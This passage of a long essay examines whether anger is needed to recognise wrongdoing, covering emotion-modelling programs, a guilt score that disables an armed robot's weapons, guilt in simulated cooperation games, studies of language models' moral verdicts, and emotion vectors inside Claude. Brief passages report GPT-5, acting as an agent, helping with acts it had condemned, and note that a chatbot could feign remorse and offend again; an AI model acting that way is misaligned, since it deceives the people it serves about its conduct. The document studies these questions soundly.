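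The model also includes a way to calculate an emotion's intensity. A program first calculates the emotion's potential from how undesirable the event was, how blameworthy the act was, and other variables such as how unexpected it was. It then subtracts a threshold, which a programmer might set high for a placid character. If the result is above zero, it is the emotion's intensity. Otherwise the emotion doesn't occur.

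Suppose a programmer builds a simulated Nadia in this way. The numbers here are invented for illustration and run from 0 to 1. A program from the German research centre DFKI uses a similar scale, from −1 to 1. The simulated Nadia has the goal of being promoted, so Colin's promotion gets an undesirability of 0.8. She also has a standard against presenting a teammate's work as one's own, so Colin's act gets a blameworthiness of 0.6. The thresholds are 0.3 for distress, 0.3 for reproach and 0.5 for anger. The potential for anger is the average of the two scores, if neither is zero. Her anger is this potential minus the threshold, or 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2.

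The programmer can now change one thing at a time and run the program again.

| Change to the program | Undesirability | Blameworthiness | Distress | Reproach | Anger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| delete the standard against taking credit | 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 | none | none |
| delete the goal of being promoted | 0 | 0.6 | none | 0.3 | none |
| raise the anger threshold to 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | none |

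Without the standard, the simulated Nadia is as distressed as before but no longer angry. She reacts to the theft exactly as she would to losing the promotion to a colleague who competed fairly. The other two changes also remove her anger, but they leave the blameworthiness at 0.6, so the program can still report that Colin did wrong and cite the standard he broke. Deleting the goal in effect makes her a bystander, which is the usual position of an AI asked for an opinion.

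A program of this kind has to compare the act with a standard before it can calculate any anger, so recognising the wrong is an input to anger. This is the priority problem in code. Reproach, like anger, has a threshold. If the programmer raises it to 0.7, the reproach disappears, but the program still holds the score of 0.6. This matters because reproach is itself an emotion in the OCC model, and a sentimentalist might otherwise argue that the program still condemns Colin through an emotion.

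A better reply for the sentimentalist is that the program only applies a standard written by a person, who may have needed anger to arrive at it. Nothing in the program counts against that. The program calculates blame first only because its programmers followed the theory, so it isn't independent evidence about human anger either.

### Characters that anticipate self-reproach

In 2013 Battaglino, Damiano and Lesmo, in *Emotional Range in Value-sensitive Deliberation*, extended the OCC model so that emotions also guide what a character does. They had in mind virtual companions and characters in interactive stories, and had not yet implemented the design. Each character has values, such as honesty. Each value has a score for its importance to the character, a score for how widely society shares it, and a list of conditions that violate it. Before acting, the character estimates what emotions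 each plan would bring and chooses the plan with the highest total:

(joy + pride) − (distress + self-reproach)

Each emotion counts for more if the plan is likely to succeed and for less if it takes a lot of effort.

In their example, Max wants a chocolate that belongs to Mary, and can either steal it or ask for it. Suppose, using invented numbers, the chocolate is worth 0.6 to Max, honesty scores 0.9 for importance and 0.8 for how widely society shares it, and both plans take an effort of 1. Stealing would work nine times in ten, so it scores 0.9 × 0.6 for joy minus 0.9 × (0.9 + 0.8) for self-reproach, or −0.99. Asking would work only four times in ten, but it violates nothing, so it scores 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24, and Max asks. If both honesty scores fall to 0.1, stealing scores 0.36 and Max steals.

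The simulated self-reproach is useful because it lets a character weigh its values against its wishes. But the program classifies the theft as dishonest whatever Max's scores are, because the act meets the condition for violating honesty. Lowering the scores changes how much the dishonesty affects his choice.

Anger at someone else follows the OCC rule. If another character's act violates a value and makes one of the observer's goals fail, the observer's anger is the sum of reproach and distress. Mary is angry because Max's theft was dishonest and spoiled her plan to have dinner with him.

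The design has a weakness in how it assigns blame. A character praises an act only if it can attribute a good motive to the person who did it, but it blames any act that violates one of its values, whatever the motive. If the condition for blame were "presents a teammate's work as his own", a simulated bystander would reproach Colin just as much if he had misunderstood an email and thought Nadia had agreed. The programmer could correct this by adding knowledge and consent to the condition, but not by making the character more prone to anger.

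Battaglino and Damiano later asked people what they expected story characters to feel, and the participants' answers matched the model's predictions (*A Character Model with Moral Emotions*, 2014). This suggests that the model represents moral emotions fairly well. It is weak evidence about whether the model can tell right from wrong, because the predictions were about the characters' feelings.

Some programs, such as Jonathan Gratch and Stacy Marsella's emotion model EMA, have a rule for anger but no moral standards. According to Battaglino and colleagues, EMA assigns credit and blame by how good or bad an act's results are, and generates anger and guilt without any explicit moral values. So a programmer can write something like anger without first writing down what is wrong. But such a program would presumably generate as much anger at a rival who won the promotion fairly as at Colin. Gratch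 and Marsella accept that a program needs explicit values to distinguish some emotions, such as guilt and shame.

### Learning from a victim's distress

A robot might instead start with a reaction and learn its standards from that. Balkenius, Cañamero and colleagues (2016) propose this in *Outline of a Sensory-Motor Perspective on Intrinsically Moral Agents* as an alternative to fixed rules like those in Isaac Asimov's stories. A robot could follow such rules only if it understood them fully, perceived every situation accurately and reasoned perfectly. They describe how their proposed robot might work but did not build it.

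The robot watches one person hit another, who cries out. It detects the victim's distress from voice, face or posture and lowers the value it has stored for hitting. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a machine adjusts the value of an action according to its results and then favours actions with high values. Balkenius and colleagues suggest that watching an action could activate the same motor codes in the robot as performing it, so that the robot learns from people's behaviour as it would from its own. After enough such scenes, the robot would avoid hitting without having been given a rule against it.

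This is closer to Prinz's theory than the OCC programs are, because the unfavourable reaction comes before any standard. It also resembles Blair's explanation of how most children learn not to hurt others. But anger comes after this first reaction and still follows an appraisal, since Balkenius and colleagues want the robot to feel anger or compassion once it has worked out that one person is hurt and that the other is responsible.

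Distress is also an unreliable sign of wrongdoing. A robot that watched a dentist at work might learn by the same process that injections are bad. Balkenius and colleagues would give the robot further abilities, including working out who caused what and what people are trying to achieve, and with these it might learn that the dentist is helping. The learning process alone also doesn't settle how the robot should value the victim. Balkenius and colleagues note that the robot might lower the value it gives to someone who gets hit, or raise it to compensate, and that both happen in different situations.

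Some wrongs cause no distress that a robot could see at the time. Balkenius and colleagues give the example of raising a flag upside down in a community that considers this terrible, and admit that a first, minimal robot couldn't be expected to learn it. Similarly, a robot at Colin's presentation would see him beaming and the directors applauding, and might learn that presenting a colleague's work is good. Even if it saw Nadia's distress when the directors announced the promotion, it would have to connect that distress with something Colin had done earlier.

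Language would help, because people could then tell the robot about such norms. Balkenius and colleagues also accept that the robot would pick up the morality of the people around it, whether or not they set a good example.

### A guilt score for an armed robot

In *An ethical adaptor* (2009), Ronald Arkin and Patrick Ulam, roboticists at the Georgia Institute of Technology, presented a working prototype that uses guilt to restrict what a robot does. They used the battlefield as their example but expected the method to suit other robots, such as those that care for the elderly. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2016) describes how the prototype performed in a simulated war zone.

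The robot's guilt is a number that can only rise during a mission. It rises when operators criticise the robot, or when the robot finds after firing that it has done more damage than it estimated beforehand. In one test, a simulated unmanned helicopter bombs an enemy unit after estimating that no civilians will be harmed. The bomb kills two noncombatants and badly damages a nearby building. The program counts 1 point for each noncombatant killed, 50 for deaths beyond what the target's importance justified, and 25 for excessive damage to buildings. It then multiplies the total by 0.75, because the mission is of medium importance:

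0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75

The guilt value can rise to a maximum of 100. The program switches off each class of weapon at a set threshold, and the most destructive weapons have the lowest thresholds. A value of 57.75 is enough to switch off the bombs. The helicopter then attacks its next target with missiles and kills more noncombatants. This raises the guilt value to the maximum, and the program switches off every weapon until an operator overrides it or people review the mission. The helicopter can still carry out reconnaissance.

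The robot's guilt variable works much like penalty points on a driving licence. It is a sensible precaution because it makes the robot less destructive once its estimates have proved unreliable, even if nobody yet knows why they were wrong. It would work equally well if the programmers had named it "error count". Arkin and colleagues deny that the robot experiences guilt as a human might.

The moral content is in the weights, which Arkin and colleagues chose arbitrarily for the demonstration. The same deaths and damage would add 77 points of guilt on a low-importance mission but only 38.5 on a high-importance one. Before the robot can calculate any guilt, somebody has to settle the moral question of whether a mission's importance should halve the penalty for killing civilians.

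A separate component, the ethical governor, checks each attack against a list of prohibitions before the robot fires, without using guilt. In another test, a simulated aircraft finds enemy soldiers attending a funeral in an area where it has permission to attack. The governor blocks the attack because the program treats the cemetery as a cultural landmark, which the laws of war protect. So in this robot, the component that identifies forbidden attacks has no emotion, and guilt plays a part only after something has gone wrong. But the governor detects only the wrongs its list covers. It would have allowed an attack on the same soldiers mourning in an open field, unless another rule forbade it.

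Arkin and colleagues did not model compassion, partly because they lacked good theories of how it works. They argue that a robot that strictly obeys the laws of war still shows compassion, because the laws contain so much of it. It would be more accurate to credit that compassion to the people who wrote the laws.

### Guilt in a population of players

Guilt might also help machines cooperate with one another. In *The evolutionary advantage of guilt*, published in the *Journal of the Royal Society Interface*, Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han (2025) tested whether guilt could survive among simple simulated players that tend to copy whoever is doing best.

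The players meet in pairs for ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player can cooperate, which takes 1 point from its own score and adds 2 to its partner's, or defect, which changes neither score. Two cooperators therefore gain 1 point each, and two defectors gain nothing. If only one player defects, it gains 2 points and the cooperator loses 1. A player always scores higher in a single round by defecting, but both players score higher if they cooperate throughout than if they both defect throughout.

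Some players have no guilt, and either always cooperate or always defect. For the others, guilt is a loss of points after defecting. Some of these keep defecting and losing points, while others cooperate from the second round on. Cimpeanu and colleagues also distinguish non-social from social guilt. A player with non-social guilt loses points for every defection, even against a partner that defects without remorse. A player with social guilt gives up further points to check on its partner, and if the partner defects without remorse, the player loses no points for guilt and goes on defecting.

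Guilt has to be fairly expensive to work. If it costs less than cooperating does, a player loses less by defecting and paying the penalty than by reforming. But it can't cost too much either. Cimpeanu and colleagues calculate that, over ten rounds, reformers with social guilt have the advantage over remorseless defectors if

guilt cost + 11 × checking cost < 9 × (benefit of cooperation − cost of cooperation)

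With the payoffs above, the right-hand side is 9. If checking costs 0.5, guilt must therefore cost less than 3.5.

The outcome also depends on which players meet. When every player could meet every other, social guilt spread only if players lost few points by checking, and it did best when they lost about as many points through guilt as by cooperating. Non-social guilt died out because defectors who felt no remorse exploited the players who had it. On a grid of 900 players who met only their four neighbours, guilt-prone players formed clusters that gave them some protection. Social guilt dominated there when players lost few points by checking and anything from about 1 to 8 points through guilt. Non-social guilt did best in networks where a few players had very many connections, provided that cooperating gave the partner 4 points instead of 2. Players also cooperated more in these networks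 than on the grid.

These results are a good reason to think that guilt can stabilise cooperation among self-interested machines, but cooperation is sometimes stable without it. When cooperating was worth 4 points on the grid, players who always cooperated and never felt guilt were the most common type over a wide range of costs.

The players don't have to work out what is wrong, because Cimpeanu and colleagues stipulate that defecting is wrong. The emotion is also only implied. *When It's Good to Feel Bad* (Rosenstock and O'Connor, 2018) explains that games of this type can represent what players do but not how they feel. Researchers can still draw conclusions about human guilt, because they know that guilt makes people behave in these ways. The same inference doesn't work for machines, because a programmer could produce the behaviour with a rule such as "after defecting, take a penalty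 and cooperate".

In Science News' *Can AI ‘feel’ guilt?*, Rosenstock says that simulations involve many assumptions, so nobody should draw strong conclusions from a single study. She also questions what could count as a real loss to an AI. Guilt protects the simulated players because it makes them lose points, but a chatbot loses nothing by apologising, and a badly behaved one could feign remorse and then offend again.

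### Wrongs that nobody specified

Suppose that, instead of using Nadia's tool, Colin feeds a year of her notes to an AI, which builds a different tool from her ideas. He presents the new tool as his own. A program whose only relevant standard forbids presenting a teammate's work as one's own might find no violation, since Nadia didn't build this tool. It would then give Colin a blameworthiness score of zero, so lowering its threshold for anger would make no difference. To recognise the wrong, the program would have to work out why the standard exists. If it exists because people deserve credit for what they contribute, as the research on plagiarism suggests, then it should cover ideas in notes as well as finished tools.

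An emotion could still help indirectly. A programmer might write a rule that makes the program search for a missing standard whenever a character is very distressed and no existing standard explains why. This would be a crude version of the clarifying role that Lorde gave to anger. The rule would make the program examine Nadia's loss, but it would do the same if she had lost the promotion fairly. The program would therefore need another way to tell a fair loss from an unfair one.

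Arkin and colleagues planned something similar for their robot. After a mission, a review of what had caused its guilt could lead to new prohibitions, but they had not implemented this part. Reviewers could learn from the guilt score that the robot had done more harm than it had predicted, or that someone had criticised it, but they would still have to decide whether it had done something a rule should forbid or had been unlucky.

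## How language models judge wrongdoing

A language model such as ChatGPT or Claude learns to predict text from a huge collection of human writing, and its developers then train it further, partly on people's ratings of its answers. Its standards come from this training rather than from a list someone wrote into it, so it can give a verdict on cases that no programmer foresaw, including Colin's use of Nadia's notes.

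*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) compared language models' verdicts with people's on 500 short cases from ETHICS, a widely used set of moral test questions. Three people judged each case. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the majority verdict in 88% to 89% of cases, and people agreed with one another about 88% of the time. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because a majority is easier to match than an individual, but the models came close to ordinary human judgement on these cases.

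Recognising a wrong also means being able to say why it is wrong. Machidon and colleagues had people and models choose which principles an act violated whenever they called it wrong, from a list of ten that included harm, justice and keeping promises. They scored the overlap between two selections from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). The overlap averaged 0.42 between two people, 0.35 between a person and a model, and 0.69 between two of the three leading models. The models' reasons therefore differed from people's only slightly more than people's reasons differed from one another's. The larger difference was that the leading models agreed with one another much more than people did.

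A model's stated reasons may also have little to do with its choice. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat (2026) used Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development to classify more than 600 answers that 13 models gave to classic dilemmas. Nearly all the answers, from small and large models alike, belonged to the highest stages, which few people reach. Yet some models systematically chose actions that didn't fit the reasons they gave. A sophisticated explanation is therefore weak evidence that a model has understood a case.

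### Models and professional ethicists

Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, compared advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes an ethics column for The New York Times. According to the news site The Decoder, 900 people rated the advice on 50 dilemmas. They found the model's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced. But they may have preferred the model's advice because of how it was written. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* argues this about a similar experiment, in which raters preferred GPT-4's moral explanations to those of university students.

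Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, tested six models on separate parts of moral reasoning, such as picking out the morally relevant facts, weighing them and reaching a conclusion. On 12 stories from published research, raters judged every model at least as good as lay people on every part. The researchers then used 12 new stories with morally loaded words removed and the relevant facts buried among irrelevant ones. Three of the six models did worse than lay people at picking out the relevant facts, though all six still gave reasons and reached conclusions about as well as lay people. Professional philosophers did no better than lay people on any part.

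The comparison somewhat favours the humans, since Kilov and colleagues used the best human answer to each story but each model's first answer. The weakness still matters, because anger is supposed to help with attention. Colin's theft might be one line in a long project history, with nobody calling it theft. But the other three models had no such difficulty with the new stories, and there is no reason to think they were any angrier. A model can apparently overcome the weakness without anger, whatever its cause.

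Newer models look stronger. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) used dilemmas for which philosophers had listed the points a good analysis should cover. When GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro discussed 100 of these dilemmas freely, they scored between 68% and 72% against the philosophers' lists. When the models wrote such lists themselves, they scored between 84% and 89%. However, Llama 3.2 3B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, scored 81% at writing lists. Zhu and Lazar infer that even small models have a good deal of moral knowledge. The automated judge may also have been lenient, or long lists may match some points by luck.

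### Moral wrongs and breaches of custom

Language models mostly distinguish moral wrongs from other broken rules, whereas Blair's psychopaths tended to treat every broken rule as a moral wrong. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, tested 14 fairly small models on pairs of phrases that differed in morality, manners, prudence, taste or the quality of someone's evidence. One moral pair was comforting a crying child and mocking one. Asked to complete a sentence saying what the difference was "a matter of", the models favoured the same standard as human annotators 81% to 92% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

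Liga and colleagues also examined the models' internal components and found that the same ones helped produce every kind of verdict. Removing them weakened the models' preference for the better act by about a fifth to a quarter, under both moral and non-moral standards. So these models can distinguish a theft from a rude remark, but they seem to judge both using largely the same components.

*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compares models' ratings of short stories with people's. Most of the models gave breaches of mere social norms an average score of about zero, and only the Grok and Meta models rated them at least as severely as people did. Both studies suggest that models make the distinction Blair was testing, though neither repeats his question of whether an act would still be wrong if the rules allowed it.

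Harmless taboos, acts that hurt nobody but that most people condemn, are a harder case. *Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* describes how GPT-4o, o1-preview and GPT-5 judged such acts. The models were slightly more lenient than people. Their ratings of wrongness tracked how much an act would bother someone, not how much harm it would do, as people's emotional judgements also tend to. When GPT-5 acted as an agent, it often helped with acts it had condemned.

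### What models know about feelings

Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave six models five tests that psychologists use on people. One question is what a man is most likely to feel when his unpleasant supervisor leaves, and the answer is relief. Each model took each test ten times, and the researchers compared the average scores with those of the people, mostly students, who took the tests when psychologists first tried them out.

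| What the test asks | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| which emotion a situation would cause | 78% | 60% |
| which two emotions a longer story describes | 85% | 67% |
| how someone in a bad situation should respond | 78% | 52% |
| how to handle one's own emotions at work | 86% | 56% |
| how to handle a colleague's emotions | 75% | 45% |

The models could have seen some of these questions during training, since full lists for several of the tests are online. But ChatGPT-4 also wrote new versions of all five tests. Most of its questions were not close copies of the originals, and 467 people found the new tests about as difficult overall. Writing such tests would be hard using memorised answers alone. On the first test, a model that has learned appraisal theory from textbooks also has an advantage over a student who has only felt the emotions, because the answers come from that theory.

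More recent tests show gaps in this knowledge. *CAREBench* (2026), which covers six models, reports that a model can name the right emotion but have a poor grasp of the appraisal behind it. In Nadia's case, a model that predicts her anger but attributes it to disappointment over the promotion has missed that Colin took something from her. *AttuneBench* (2026) compared 11 models in emotional conversations and found that those best at tracking a person's feelings were not reliably the best at responding to them.

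Still, current models represent anger, at least in ordinary cases, so they meet the modest requirement that a judge should know Nadia has reason to be angry. These tests cannot show whether a model also simulates anger or has it.

### Emotional wording and changed verdicts

A verdict based on reasons should not depend on an unrelated mood. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) adapted the disgust experiments for language models. They placed short stories before moral questions, some pleasant, some neutral and some unpleasant, such as one about a foul smell. After an unpleasant story, Qwen3-4B was over 20% more likely to call other people's acts wrong than with no story, and over 15% more likely than after a neutral one. GPT-4.1's judgements of other people did not change significantly.

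Llama-3.2-3B became over 30% less likely to choose the right action in easy cases after an unpleasant story, but pleasant and neutral stories also made it choose worse. Compared with neutral stories, unpleasant ones lowered the models' scores in these cases by at most slightly over 10%, so much of the apparent effect of emotion was distraction.

Small changes in wording can alter a model's answer even without an emotional story. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, a review of the research, cites a 2024 study of 20 models in which even the best gave the same answer to differently worded versions of a hard dilemma only 60% to 80% of the time.

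Not every response to emotional wording is a mistake, though. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) added vivid descriptions of suffering to dilemmas in which breaking a rule would relieve it. In other versions they spelled out the consequences or made the victim a relative. Most of the 22 models became 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. In a survey of 132 people, the vivid descriptions also raised support for breaking the rule, by about 10 points. The models generally responded more strongly to the consequences, while people responded most to the family tie.

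### Saim and Jiang's experiment

In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) attributed the emotion to the person whose act the model was judging. They took 4,678 disputed situations from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and 1,008 claims about what someone deserves from the ETHICS dataset. For each, GPT-5.1 picked a fitting positive emotion (compassion, gratitude, joy, love, pride or relief) and a negative one (anger, disgust, embarrassment, fear, remorse or sadness). It then added them using templates such as "Feeling joy, ..." or "Out of anger, ...", without saying why the person felt that way. In one example, a person bought a pedigree puppy instead of adopting from a shelter, feeling joy in one version and remorse in the other.

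Seven models rated the original and both altered versions on a scale from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). The table's middle columns give the average change in rating on the Reddit cases. The last column gives the share of reversals on the ETHICS claims, first for positive and then for negative emotions.

| Model | Positive emotion | Negative emotion | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
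| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 | 18%, 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 | −0.52 | 11%, 20% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | +0.12 | 14%, 16% |
| Qwen-3-30B | +0.64 | +0.15 | 3%, 4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.47 | −0.45 | 7%, 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 | 4%, 3% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 | 3%, 4% |

Adding a positive emotion generally made the models rate an act as more acceptable, and adding a negative one made them rate it as less acceptable. The more capable models changed their ratings less. The ETHICS dataset groups its claims in fours, two reasonable and two unreasonable. For example, someone can reasonably expect her boyfriend to take her to dinner because it is their anniversary, but not because she cheated on him. The most worrying result is that adding the same emotion to all four claims sometimes changed which pair a model rated higher.

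Several features of the experiment could have inflated these figures. Saim and Jiang's formula counts ties as reversals, along with changes from the wrong order to the right one. They also didn't test a version with a neutral addition such as "On Tuesday", so some reversals may be due to the rewording alone. And the models saw all three versions together, with an instruction to consider how much the emotions changed the act's acceptability, which encourages different ratings. GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash still changed very little.

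Unlike the other negative emotions, remorse usually raised the ratings. In a separate set of cases on which most people agree, it raised Qwen-3-30B's ratings by 1.79 points. Saim and Jiang suggest that the models have learned to treat remorse as an admission of wrongdoing, which people tend to forgive. Relief often lowered the ratings, perhaps because someone who feels relieved may have expected to get into trouble.

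If this is right, the models are confusing whether an act is acceptable with how harshly to judge the person who did it. Remorse would be a reason to go easier on Colin, but it wouldn't make taking Nadia's credit any more acceptable. Other emotions can legitimately affect the verdict because they are evidence of motive. Cutting off a relative out of disgust may show the ill will that Strawson thought resentment responds to, while doing so out of compassion may not. So some of the shifts may be good moral judgement. The experiment varies the emotion of the person in the story, so it does not test whether an emotional state in the judge helps or hinders judgement.

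For comparison, four people rated 100 of the Reddit situations. Their average rating was 3.82 for the originals, 4.02 with a positive emotion and 4.07 with a negative one. Saim and Jiang conclude that people don't show the models' pattern. Four raters are too few to establish this, especially as they disagreed. Negative emotions lowered one rater's average by 0.26 and raised another's by 0.85. Remorse made acts more acceptable to all four, so the people and the models agree on the oddest result. GPT-5.1's average shifts are also about as small as the raters', so any difference between people and models is clear only for the weaker models.

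### Learning from people who get angry

Models can tell many wrongs from innocent acts and from bad manners, and the better ones are not misled by a few emotional words. This does not show that anger is unnecessary for learning right from wrong, because the models learned from people who do get angry, as Saim and Jiang point out about their own results. Online arguments, news and social media record emotional judgements, so a model can learn which feelings go with which verdicts without reasoning about feelings.

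The verdicts themselves could have the same origin. Thousands of people have complained online about colleagues who stole their ideas, and thousands more have replied indignantly on their behalf. A model that condemns Colin may be repeating their conclusions. Human feeling may also influence the verdicts when developers train a model on people's preferences between answers, because moral emotions can guide those preferences.

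Some evidence suggests that models inherit their judgements from particular communities. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) reports that models rated the same conduct differently in different languages. When the description was ambiguous, they rated extortion by the state and betrayal within an organisation as markedly less acceptable in Danish and Japanese than in Hindi and Bengali. These differences match perceived levels of corruption in public life where the languages are spoken. A reasoner working from the facts alone should have reached the same verdict in every language. The result does not show that emotion originally produced the inherited judgements.

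*Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* concludes that the structure of intuitive moral judgement can emerge "from linguistic data alone". That may be true, but linguistic data can record people's feelings. Koenigs's patients raised a similar difficulty because they may also have learned from emotions, though in their case the emotions were their own. If a language model has no anger, its success shows only that a learner can make such judgements without having been angry itself.

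Testing models on new kinds of wrongdoing doesn't settle whether their judgments depend on human anger. A model might correctly condemn Colin for feeding Nadia's notes to an AI even if nobody in its training data had discussed such a case. But it would be extending a pattern that could still have come from angry people.

To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to change what a model learns from. They could train several models from scratch on equal amounts of text:

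| Training text | Anger, guilt and similar emotions | Moral verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | kept | kept |
| calm | removed | kept |
| verdict-free | kept | removed |
| bare facts | removed | removed |

Training a model on calm text alone would not be enough, since a law against theft or a sentence in a staff handbook may contain no emotion and still exist because people were once furious. The most important model would be the bare-facts one, which would learn what people want, what they agree to, what they lose and how their plans fail, but not what anyone condemns. Researchers would give this model and the verdict-free model a definition of "wrong", such as a version of Scanlon's test that compares the strength of people's objections. They would then ask all four models about unfamiliar cases.

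If the bare-facts model did about as well as the ordinary one, a reasoner could learn to recognise wrongs without relying on the results of anyone's anger. If it failed while the verdict-free model succeeded, people's emotions would seem to carry information that the facts about their interests do not. If the bare-facts and verdict-free models both failed and the calm model succeeded, the models would seem to depend on conclusions that people had already reached. Testing the models on questions about prudence or evidence, like those of Liga and colleagues, would show whether removing so much text had made a model worse at judgement in general.

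Nobody seems to have run this experiment. *Mini Minds* (2023) describes a limited precedent, in which researchers built two small models, Bebeshka and Zlata, and tested them on the ETHICS benchmark. But they trained Bebeshka further on the ETHICS tasks and showed Zlata a few solved examples, which would reintroduce human verdicts.

The filtering would be difficult too. Words such as "steal", "betray" and "victim" already contain a judgement, and people write more about events that upset them, so even a bare list of facts would reflect what had made someone angry. If the bare-facts model failed, the reason would be unclear, because the filtering might have removed too much ordinary knowledge of human life along with the verdicts. A success would be more informative, provided that the definition of "wrong" did not reintroduce those verdicts.

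## Anger patterns inside language models

Researchers can run a cheaper experiment without changing the training text. They can record a trained model's internal activity while it considers an act, look for a pattern that goes with anger, and then strengthen or weaken that pattern to see what changes. Unlike the experiment by Saim and Jiang, this one can vary a state inside the model that is judging the act.

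In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) used the method on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which their employer, Anthropic, released in 2025. They had reason to expect such patterns. An angry customer writes a different message from a satisfied one, so a model can predict people's writing better if it represents their emotions.

### How to extract an anger pattern

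A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer of the network, every token has its own list of numbers. These numbers are the model's activity, and one can picture each list as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions.

Sofroniew and colleagues started with 171 emotion words, including "angry", "indignant", "resentful" and "guilty". They had Claude write 12 stories for each emotion on each of 100 topics, or 205,200 stories in all, and told it never to name the emotion. They then fed the stories back to the model and averaged its activity over each one from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. The emotion vector for anger is the difference between two averages:

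anger vector = average activity on angry stories − average activity across all the emotions

Because every topic appears with every emotion, the subtraction removes most of what the topic contributes. In one topic, a person finds their article published under someone else's name. Claude wrote about this happening to an angry person, a calm one and a happy one.

The vector could still include features of the text that have nothing to do with emotion. To reduce these, Sofroniew and colleagues recorded the model's activity on emotionless conversations and found the main directions in which it varied, enough to account for half the variation. They then subtracted whatever part of the anger vector lay along those directions:

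cleaned vector = v − (v · u₁)u₁ − (v · u₂)u₂ − ...

Here v is the original vector, and u₁, u₂ and so on are the neutral directions, each of length 1. The dot product v · u₁ is how far v extends along u₁. The anger pattern is active to the extent that the model's activity points in the same direction as the cleaned vector.

To steer the model, researchers add a multiple of the vector to the model's activity while it runs. At a strength of 0.1, the added vector is one tenth as long as the model's typical activity. At a negative strength, they subtract the vector instead.

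The vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. When a user mentioned taking a painkiller, changing only the number from a safe dose to a dangerous one made the "afraid" vector more active.

But the method does not fully separate anger from its usual cause. One topic is a neighbour's tree falling on someone's property, and in an angry story about it, the neighbour had ignored three requests to trim the tree. In another angry story, about a neighbour who turns out to be rich, the neighbour had said times were hard to persuade the angry character to share the cost of clearing his snow. Claude apparently added these wrongs to explain the anger. The "angry" vector may therefore partly encode that somebody has behaved badly.

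### Whose anger the vector measures

One test prompt closely resembles Nadia's case. The user writes that a coworker has taken credit for their work for months and has just won a promotion for a project the user built alone. The "angry" vector responded to this prompt, as Sofroniew and colleagues had expected. But the user also wants to scream, so the vector may have responded to the user's anger rather than the coworker's wrongdoing.

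The model uses the same emotion vectors for everyone. When a text describes one person's emotion and then another's, a later reference to either person reactivates the vector for that person's emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues found separate patterns for the current speaker's emotion and the other speaker's, but neither was specific to Claude.

The vectors are also active only while the emotion is relevant to the words the model is reading or about to write. Nadia, by contrast, might stay angry with Colin all week, even while working on something else. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a lasting record of a speaker's emotion and found no convincing evidence of one, although the model can recover the emotion from earlier text when it becomes relevant.

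The model's response to a request about gambling is better evidence of a reaction to wrongdoing, because nobody in the request is angry. A user says that some young people on low incomes spend heavily on a mobile puzzle game, and asks for features to keep them engaged. The "angry" vector was active while the model reasoned that this would exploit vulnerable people. It was somewhat less active during the refusal, and much less active when the model asked whether it could help with something else. In transcripts from the model's training, the vector was also active when the model refused to design features that would exploit children's brain development.

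The anger vector being active while a model recognises wrongdoing does not show that the recognition depends on it. The model might first identify the harm and then represent anger as the fitting response, as a program based on the OCC model does. In the gambling case, the vector was active on sentences where the model was already stating the harm.

Sofroniew and colleagues found the case by ranking more than 6,000 transcripts by how active each vector was and reading the top fifty for each. With this method they were bound to find cases with a lot of anger, and would have missed any in which the model calmly recognised a wrong.

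When users insulted Claude, however, telling it that it was useless or a joke, it usually replied calmly and the "angry" vector stayed inactive. Another pattern became active, which Sofroniew and colleagues call "anger deflection" because it goes with anger that a situation suggests but the speaker doesn't express. This pattern stayed inactive when users described injustices to other people, such as a hospital ruining the career of a nurse who had reported abuse.

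### Hostility and disliked tasks

Sofroniew and colleagues also measured the vectors on a fixed list of 64 activities, which avoids choosing cases for their anger. They had the model choose between pairs of activities and gave each activity a score, similar to a chess rating, that rose the more often the model preferred it. They then asked the model how it would feel about each activity and measured the vectors as it read the description.

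The more active the "hostile" vector was, the less the model tended to prefer the activity (r = −0.74). The correlation accounts for about 55% of the variation in preference. Across individual activities, hostility is only loosely related to wrongdoing.

| Activity | "Hostile" vector | Preference score |
|---|---|---|
| help someone stalk and harass an ex-partner | 0.029 | 596 |
| help someone defraud elderly people | 0.022 | 583 |
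| be compared unfavourably to another AI | 0.012 | 1070 |
| be interrupted while explaining something | 0.005 | 1215 |
| help plan a terrorist attack | 0.005 | 568 |
| put data into tables | −0.009 | 1374 |
| do boring work | −0.024 | 1159 |

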